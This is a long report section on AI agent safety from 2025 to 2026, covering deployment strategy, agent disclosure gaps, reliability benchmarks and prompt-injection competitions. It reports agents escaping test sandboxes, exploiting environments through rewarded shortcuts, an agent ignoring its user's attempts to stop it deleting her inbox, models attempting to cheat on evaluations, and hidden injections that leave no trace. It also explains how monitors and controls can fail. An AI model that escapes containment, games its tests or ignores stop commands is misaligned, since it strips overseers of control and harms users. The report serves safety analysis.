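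The claim that small steps give society time to adapt also lost support within the company. That month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that nobody was prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence kept rising so quickly, according to MyJoyOnline. The public had by then been using ChatGPT for almost four years, so either the steps had not prepared people well enough or they were no longer small. In November, Altman said it would be "very bad" if the world and AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

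OpenAI now describes three stages. It trains and tests a model in a sandbox with no live internet access, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally releases it to customers. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and the company accepts that this slows releases. On 30 November it proposed a similar rule for the whole industry that would require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

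In 2023 OpenAI expected to learn much of what it needed from public use. Under the newer approach, it does more of this learning internally, where failures are easier to contain. The public gets less practice with each system before its release and has to rely on OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

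## The view that agent safety is an ordinary engineering and security problem

Many security specialists, and some AI researchers, think companies can make agents safe enough without knowing in much detail how models behave. People who want to hold agents back and people who want to release them in stages both expect safety to come from learning this. But an agent is software, so whoever runs it can decide which files it opens, which websites it visits and how much money it spends. On this view, computer security and accident prevention already supply many of the methods, and the hard part is getting companies to use them.

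### Safety without a complete science of the model

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer complaints and pay refunds. Nobody at the shop can predict everything the agent will do, but the staff can limit the damage. They can let it see only the current customer's orders, following the security rule of least privilege, which gives each person or program the minimum access its task requires. They can log every refund and hold each payment for a day so someone can cancel it. A circuit breaker can stop all refunds when the total passes a set amount in an hour. These precautions work the same way whether the model misread a complaint or a customer tricked it with a prompt injection.

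Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor collect many such methods in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Some come from finance, where the Flash Crash of 2010 led to new circuit breakers on trading. Safety engineers also have formal ways to look for weak points before an accident. In one of them, STAMP, they treat an organisation and its machines as a structure of controls and look for ways control could fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this method to AI.

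Road safety suggests that limits can work without a complete science of what they control, since nobody has a complete science of drivers. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) recounts that Britain scrapped its speed limits in 1931, and that cars killed more than 7,000 people in 1934. The government set a 30 mph limit in built-up areas the next year, and police enforced it with unmarked cars and more than 75,000 fines. Deaths fell by over 10% in the first year. With later improvements to roads, cars and medical care, deaths per kilometre travelled have fallen by about 99%. But this history also supports people who would rather wait, because the rules came only after thousands of deaths, and about 70% of the people killed in 1934 were walking or cycling.

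Companies also need a reason to pay for precautions, because a careless firm can save money while other people bear the cost of its accidents. Liability provides that reason by making the firm pay for those accidents. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* recounts how Air Canada lost a tribunal case in 2024 after arguing that it was not responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund. An insurer that covered such claims would also have a reason to inspect a firm's precautions.

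Narayanan and Kapoor think carelessness has badly hurt some self-driving car companies. Cruise fell behind its more careful rival Waymo, largely because it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These examples are few, and a crash is easy to trace to the car. They admit that markets and regulators did much less about social media, whose harms are harder to trace. Agents can cause harms of both kinds, easy and hard to trace. A shop will soon notice if its agent deletes a database, but it may never learn that the agent leaked a customer's address.

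### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that society will have time to put controls in place. They call AI "normal technology" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they don't mean it is mundane or predictable. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that he expects AI to transform the world over decades, because so much has to happen between a new capability and its effects.

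A laboratory may produce a better model in months, but someone then has to build a product with it, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained much only after their owners redesigned them around production lines.

Adoption is slowest where errors can do serious harm. A program can learn chess by playing against itself for a few hours, because losing a game harms nobody. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, and developers could not safely expand each trial very far beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be similarly gradual with agents, trusting them with important tasks only after they have done well on minor ones. An agent that ignores instructions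 would therefore fail early. This resembles OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, except that customers set the pace. A hospital, for example, can refuse to use an agent that its developer has already released.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing, partly because the data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The example shows why organisations should adopt such systems slowly, but they sometimes adopt them before anyone has found a serious mistake.

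Slow adoption does not protect against criminals. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work. They want governments to respond by building resilience, which includes strengthening the systems that attackers would target. They prefer this to restricting access to powerful models because such restrictions rely on "a single chokepoint".

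Their argument would be weaker if organisations adopted agents quickly for important work. In 2025 they wrote that regulators might then act too late, but that they had not yet seen this happen. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* raises a more basic doubt. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start helps people prepare only if they can learn from it what to expect later.

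### Better security as a way to speed up adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor see slow adoption as partly protective, but others who trust in security engineering see it mainly as a problem. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Mahmood (2026) argues that good security would let American companies, government agencies and soldiers use agents sooner. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, published the paper in May 2026. Mahmood cites a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that security concerns about agents "hinder adoption today" in federal agencies.

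Mahmood wants the government to set security standards for AI developers and publish guidance for organisations that use agents. Shared standards would reduce the disadvantage to a laboratory that monitors when its rivals don't, since monitoring takes money and computing power that could otherwise go into improving its models. He also wants regulators to confirm that laboratories can share information about threats without breaking competition law.

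Mahmood puts less faith in asking a person to approve each action, because this is slow and expensive, and busy people may approve requests without checking them. He prefers to combine people with automated monitors. A small model that the company trusts can monitor a larger one and flag suspicious actions for a further check. Experiments suggest that this can catch misbehaving agents with little human effort. But he also cites an experiment in which attackers used prompt injections to extract sensitive information even with every existing defence switched on.

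He concedes that developers cannot yet make models as reliable as the government expects weapons systems and critical infrastructure to be. He therefore asks Congress to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on research into understanding and controlling models. He wants faster adoption, but he agrees with many of its critics that the science is not yet good enough for the most dangerous uses.

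The Trump administration has a similar aim. Its AI Action Plan called for research into the same problems, and Trump has said he wants "the best and most secure technology" deployed rapidly, according to ITWeb. Nvidia, which makes the chips that run many AI systems, launched an Open Agent Safety Platform in 2026. The platform monitors agents from the outside and stops them when they exceed permitted limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that society will realise AI's potential only "if we solve AI safety". Nvidia is a vendor that gains when more people use agents, so its support for this approach is not evidence that the platform works.

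The government's statements are good evidence that security worries delay adoption, but much weaker evidence that better standards would make agents safe enough. A standard could even do harm if it made customers trust agents more than the added protection justified.

### The 2026 incidents as negligence

According to Narayanan and Kapoor in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), cybersecurity specialists mostly blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's poor precautions and saw no new milestone in what AI could do. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) supports part of this reading. In several of that summer's incidents, agents got out of their tests through an unintended opening, such as an internet connection or a configuration error.

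On this view, calling AI agents "rogue" draws attention away from the companies behind them. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the term an unhelpful way of treating software as human. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express that companies describe AI as autonomous when it causes a spectacular accident and as a mere tool when the harm is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering" because both descriptions shift blame away from the company.

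Negligence is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so the company could not have fixed it beforehand. OpenAI also found that its training may have contributed, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Better isolation could have contained those agents, but it would not have removed what they had learned. OpenAI concluded that preventing such incidents would require work on models' behaviour as well as security.

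Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position. They think known methods would have prevented the attack, but say that controlling agents is "not a solved problem" and will require more research as agents improve. They would put extra money into controls outside the models before changes to the models themselves. They also want companies to be liable for harm their agents cause during development and testing. *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products* quotes Huang's advice: "If the product is not safe, just don’t release it." That advice does not cover accidents before release, like this one.

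The incidents also led Narayanan and Kapoor to correct their 2025 essay, which paid too little attention to accidents before release, was too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They still think the incidents support their belief in gradual change, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

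Their second correction most weakens the claim that existing methods are enough. OpenAI had the money and expertise to use those methods but did not use them well enough. If a leading laboratory fails to take known precautions, a small firm installing its first agent may do worse. The negligence reading therefore supports stronger rules and liability more than it supports leaving safety to the companies. The negligence reading would be much weaker if agents began to defeat serious attempts to contain them.

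### When an agent misuses access it needs

Least privilege can remove access that an agent doesn't need, but many useful jobs require dangerous access. An agent cannot tidy an inbox unless it can delete or move messages. Mahmood describes how an agent belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence, began deleting her entire inbox. It ignored her attempts to stop it, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down. No attacker was involved, and the agent used access it already had.

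An attacker can also exploit an agent's legitimate access. In 2025 researchers described EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which can read a user's email and files. A prompt injection in an ordinary-looking business email could make Copilot send private data to the attacker's computers. Firewalls and antivirus programs did not help, because the email contained only text and Copilot was reading and responding to it as usual.

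Monitoring is harder when the same action can be harmless or harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. They therefore argue for defences outside the model, but an outside monitor may also lack that context. If it detects an agent deleting 500 emails, it still has to determine whether the user wanted them deleted.

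Defenders of the engineering approach can reply that permissions are only one layer. Yue's agent could have moved messages to a folder she could recover them from, and a circuit breaker could have stopped it after the first 50. Neither measure would undo a leak. To prevent one, a company could block the agent that reads outside email from opening private files, though this would make it less useful.

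Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, accepts outside controls as an extra layer of defence. But he worries that people have come to expect misbehaving models and respond only when the misbehaviour interferes with a planned use. A company can then improve its safeguards without fixing the cause of the misbehaviour.

The two versions of the engineering view lead to different advice about jobs where an agent needs broad access and could do permanent damage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be slowest to use agents in these jobs, and they exclude military AI from their 2025 argument. Mahmood expects intelligence agencies to benefit from agents that can read both classified files and internet material, but warns that attackers could use the internet connection to steal the secrets.

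## How fast agents were released, and what their makers disclosed

Between January and October 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several smaller companies released agents that could operate a web browser, a computer or a programmer's tools. The table lists the main launches.

| Month (2025) | Developer | Agent | What it does, and who could use it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI | Operator | Uses websites. American subscribers to the most expensive plan |
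| February | Anthropic | Claude Code | Writes and runs code. Limited preview |
| March | Butterfly Effect | Manus | Carries out general tasks on a remote computer. By invitation |
| May | OpenAI | Codex | Works on software in a sandbox. Preview for paying customers |
| May | Anthropic | Claude Code | General release |
| June | Google | Gemini CLI | Writes and runs code. Free preview |
| July | Perplexity | Comet | A browser with a built-in agent. Subscribers to the most expensive plan |
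| July | OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent | Browses, runs code and produces documents. Paying subscribers |
| September | Opera | Neon | A browser with a built-in agent. Early access for a fee |
| October | OpenAI | AgentKit | Lets companies build their own agents. Developers |
| October | Google | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Clicks and types on web pages. Preview for developers |
| October | OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | A browser with a built-in agent. Mac users |

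Developers released most of these agents to a limited group first, as supporters of iterative deployment recommend, but the time between stages could be short. Staufer and colleagues date Claude Code's first release to 24 February and its general release to 22 May, less than three months later.

Launches continued in 2026. Early in the year, an open-source agent called OpenClaw drew worldwide attention, along with Moltbook, a social network only for agents. New models also changed agents already on sale, so a list of product launches understates how often agents changed. Claude Code, for example, can run on any Claude model, so customers who switched to a newer model got a different agent under the same name.

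### How the AI Agent Index chose and described 30 agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index shows what the companies told the public about these products. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates, which they found by asking AI research tools. They compared the list with other directories and consulted two experts on Chinese AI, then kept the agents that met three sets of criteria as of 31 December 2025:

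- **Agency.** The agent could work at L2 or above, make at least three tool calls without help, change things on a computer and handle varied tasks.
- **Impact.** The agent or its developer was prominent by at least one measure, such as 10,000 web searches or a company valuation of $1 billion.
- **Practicality.** Members of the public could use the agent for general tasks without knowing how to program.

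The last criterion excluded GitHub Copilot, which only helps with code. Claude Code qualified because it can do other kinds of work by writing programs. The final 30 were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for jobs such as sales and customer support.

Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price and emergency stop. Each handled certain fields for all 30 agents, and a colleague reviewed every entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Fewer than a quarter replied, with substantive comments on only four agents.

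Companies released 24 of the 30 agents studied, or gave them major agentic updates, in 2024 or 2025. This is good evidence of a rush to turn products into agents, but the count covers two years and includes older products with new abilities, such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, which both date from 2022.

The released agents also differed in how much they left to the user. Chat products mostly worked at autonomy levels L1 to L3 and waited for the user between turns. Browser agents worked at L4 to L5. A user who gave Comet a task, for example, could not easily step in until it finished. Businesses usually designed enterprise agents at L1 or L2, with a person choosing each setting, but the finished agents often ran at L3 to L5. An incoming email could start one without anyone at the company noticing. Four of the 30 agents could act autonomously but had no documented way for the user to stop them.

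### What the companies published about safety

Eight of the Index's 45 fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 entries in the Index. The gaps were largest for enterprise platforms.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
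|---|---|
| Enterprise | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat | 42 of 96 (44%) |

For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. The researchers found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 agents, and could document such testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Companies published capability results somewhat more often, reporting benchmarks for nine agents.

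Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. (One passage in the paper gives the number as two, but the main findings list all four.) Disclosure was little better for the most autonomous agents. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclosed safety evaluations of agentic behaviour for only four of the 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy.

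### Laboratories and enterprise vendors

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reported the most. The researchers could fill in all eight safety fields only for Claude Code. They could fill in one each for Manus and the agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Laboratories and enterprise vendors also meant different things by safety. The laboratories' system cards dealt with catastrophic risks, misuse and what a model might do on its own. Enterprise vendors wrote mainly about data security and compliance. Many held certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which require an outside audit of how a company protects information. Buyers have good reason to want these certificates, but the audits don't measure how often an agent will make errors such as updating the wrong customer's record.

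HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses create agents by filling in templates, is a typical enterprise product. Its agents request approval for actions by default, but those that start automatically can run without approval. HubSpot hired an outside firm to try to break into the system, but published neither the methods nor the results. Breeze agents work mostly with a company's internal databases, so they have less opportunity to harm outsiders than browser agents do.

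Comet had more autonomy and more contact with strangers' websites. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. During 2025, security researchers found several ways to attack Comet with hidden instructions.

Some of this difference comes from what each company can test. OpenAI controls ChatGPT Agent's model and harness and runs the virtual computer the agent works on. HubSpot uses OpenAI's models, which it cannot inspect, and its customers decide what each agent will do. Neither HubSpot nor a customer can see everything the other has contributed. A vendor like HubSpot could still test its templates with typical tools and permissions and publish the results.

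### How to read the gaps

Because Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, the Index measures what companies disclosed, not how much they tested. They also recorded only information about the agent itself, so a vendor received no credit for safety tests that a laboratory had run on the underlying model. This was reasonable because the harness and tools affect what an agent does, but it may make vendors seem less informed than they were.

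The sample is also limited because the researchers read only English and Mandarin documents and left out specialised agents, less prominent products and agents that companies used only internally. They found no documented safety framework for most of the Chinese developers, but caution that these developers may not publish such documents.

Fuller disclosure also does not mean that an agent is safer. Eight of the 30 agents had known security incidents or reported concerns. One of them was Claude Code, which had no disclosure gaps. Well-known agents may attract more people looking for flaws.

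The Index therefore cannot establish that companies released agents without testing them. It is much stronger evidence that companies gave customers and independent researchers far too little information to check whether most of these agents were safe.

Laboratories have since published some outsiders' findings in more detail. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tested it on five tasks over 10 business days. Anthropic published METR's summary in the system card and had a chance to edit it first. METR investigated whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research, but did not assess whether it was well aligned. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations of laboratories'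 models, but none of an enterprise vendor's agent.

### How quickly the models improved

METR also produces the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, though the model may need only a few minutes.

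METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a more recent estimate of four months, or eightfold growth a year. Progress also sped up on the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than before.

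By 2026, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the most capable models. In its discussion of the test's limits, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considered measurements above that length unreliable with the tasks it had. GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem, because its score depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

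In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast but increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America, models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding tasks. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check each answer, but nobody can check as quickly whether a research idea is good.

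### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR examined Anthropic unusually closely from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees studied the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

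METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

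METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast, so something else may have been holding it back, or the employees may have overestimated how much the model helped them.

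Outsiders cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but thought they were still the right choice. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's staff did not entirely agree among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

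Much of the progress also happened out of public view. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and its staff were already using internal models for their work. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

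### How much people use agents

Faster releases do not necessarily mean that organisations trust agents with more work. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Of all respondents, 23% said their organisations were expanding their use of agents somewhere in the business, while 39% said theirs had only begun to experiment. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, warn that figures like these are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

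METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who estimated that AI tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected the figure to reach 2.5 in 2027. METR suspects that these estimates are too high. Its own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

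Records of actual work suggest slower progress than METR's time horizons do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents there handle much shorter tasks than benchmarks would predict. He attributes the gap to the test tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a machine can mark, while real work is messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, so his findings do not directly contradict METR's estimate of that company's pace.

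The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. McKinsey counted organisations that had tried agents, METR asked individuals how much AI tools helped them, and Naam looked at the tasks agents finished. Many companies could have tried agents while few relied on them, and a laboratory's own staff could use them far more than either group.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to try agents on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. McKinsey's survey fits that expectation, since most of the firms using agents in 2025 were still experimenting. But a small trial in which an agent has access to a live database can be more dangerous than a large one in which it can only read public documents. The share of firms using agents does not measure how much those firms let agents do without approval.

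## What safety research could and could not establish

A company that wants an agent to work without approval needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes, whether strangers can manipulate it, how it behaves in situations nobody planned for, and whether it has aims that tests miss. By the end of 2026, researchers could measure common mistakes and successful attacks fairly well. They had examples of failures in open settings but did not know how often they happened, and they had no reliable way to rule out hidden aims.

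### How often agents fail at ordinary tasks

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures of consistency and severity to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, contains 165 tasks in which an agent browses the web, handles files and reasons through several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times.

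Over two years, the models became much better at completing tasks but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

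An agent's mistakes matter less if its stated confidence shows which answers are doubtful, because a person can then check only those. Newer models gave better estimates of their overall success rate. On the GAIA benchmark, though, they were hardly better than older models at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some were worse.

The newest models also broke fewer rules in customer service, where the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. A language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. The study used only one harness for each set of tasks.

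A much larger test followed on 24 November 2026. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that researchers ran 12 models through 100 everyday office and household tasks in five harnesses, 53,100 runs in total. About half the runs, 26,151, produced correct work. But 2,589 of those, or about 10%, also broke a safety requirement, and would have passed a check of only the finished work.

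UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical runs. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another, so a failure rate applies to a model and harness together. The researchers did not test several popular consumer agents in their makers' own harnesses, and those products may do better or worse.

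Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, looked for patterns in 27 earlier papers covering 19 benchmarks. They found that an agent can do each part of a job well but still fail at the whole job. In a travel-planning test, GPT-4 often met individual conditions, but only 0.6% of its plans met all of them. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding separate programs to check the plans raised this to about 65%.

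Long tasks are a particular problem. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Albayaydh and colleagues think real performance falls even faster, because agents rarely notice and undo early mistakes. In one study, web agents succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10% when the same task came after a long history of other work.

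Many of these numbers come from models released between 2023 and 2025, so they are a better guide to the kinds of failure than to current failure rates. Some of the tests were also faulty. When researchers corrected one coding benchmark for leaked solutions and weak checks, an agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4%.

There is good evidence that agents fail often and inconsistently at ordinary work. How much this matters depends on who checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person.

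### How many tests a low failure rate takes

Small tests are enough to measure common mistakes. Disasters that happen once in 10,000 tasks need far larger ones.

Suppose a company runs an agent n times and sees no disaster. If each run independently has probability p of disaster, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the 95% upper bound on p, the value at which this result would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

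The table applies this to a company that can run 1,000 copies of an agent at once, for 16 hours each.

| Runs without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 16 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 days |
| 7,000 | 1 in 2,300 | Just under 5 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 200 days |

A company that allows five days for testing can therefore complete about 7,000 runs, less than a quarter of what it needs to support a claim that disasters occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. One disaster during testing would raise the requirement from 30,000 runs to about 47,000. Testing to the strictest bound in the table would take 200 days, and by then the company would probably have a newer model.

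The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future use, and neither is likely to be true. Customers connect agents to files and tools that the test did not include. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so one unusual web page could make thousands of agents fail on the same day.

Attackers break the assumptions most badly, because they look for inputs that cause failures and reuse them. Suppose only one email in a million would make an agent leak its user's files. A random test of 30,000 emails would probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it to everyone who uses the agent.

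Companies can reduce the number of tests they need by adding a second safeguard. If an agent attempts something disastrous in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks, and a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those attempts, the combined rate is below 1 in 10,000. About 300 tests of each, with no failures, would roughly support this. But multiplying the rates works only if the monitor catches the agent's real attempts at least as well as it catches the ones in the test. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent might have the same blind spots.

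Records of real use can supply far more runs than a laboratory test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes what the company's monitors caught while its own staff used the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. A laboratory would struggle to show a rate as low as 1 in 10,000. But this rate is per completion, which is a single response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds of completions for one task. If a task takes 100, the model could be making an attempt in nearly 1% of tasks. The rate also excludes any attempts the monitors missed.

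### Whether agents resist hostile input

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a public competition to attack AI agents, and the UK AI Security Institute helped judge the results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, including work in finance and healthcare. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly.

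Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack, so companies could not count on general progress to solve the problem.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the competition. It ended in early April, before OpenAI released Codex, ChatGPT Agent or Atlas. The laboratories therefore already had good reason to expect that attackers could manipulate their agents, though nobody knew how to prevent it.

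A second competition set attackers a harder goal, which was to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many users of highly autonomous agents read only the final reply, so they would not have noticed these attacks.

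Success rates stayed roughly constant throughout the competition, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind because the attackers could see the whole conversation before they attacked, which real criminals usually can't. Each attacker had a single turn, so the results don't cover attacks that develop over a longer exchange.

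A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, more than 99% of attackers would have succeeded within 100. That only 63% did suggests that some situations are very hard to attack and others are easy, a difference the average doesn't show.

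A company cannot safely apply attack success rates from one setting to another, because they can differ widely. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, one attempt in six succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern at OpenAI, whose model resisted attacks in the chat well but did worse when they came through tools and outside content.

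### What agents do in open settings

Most tests give an agent a fixed task and check for failures that the designers expected. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks giving six agents work, talking to them and trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had email, a chat server, long-term storage and permission to run commands on isolated virtual computers. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

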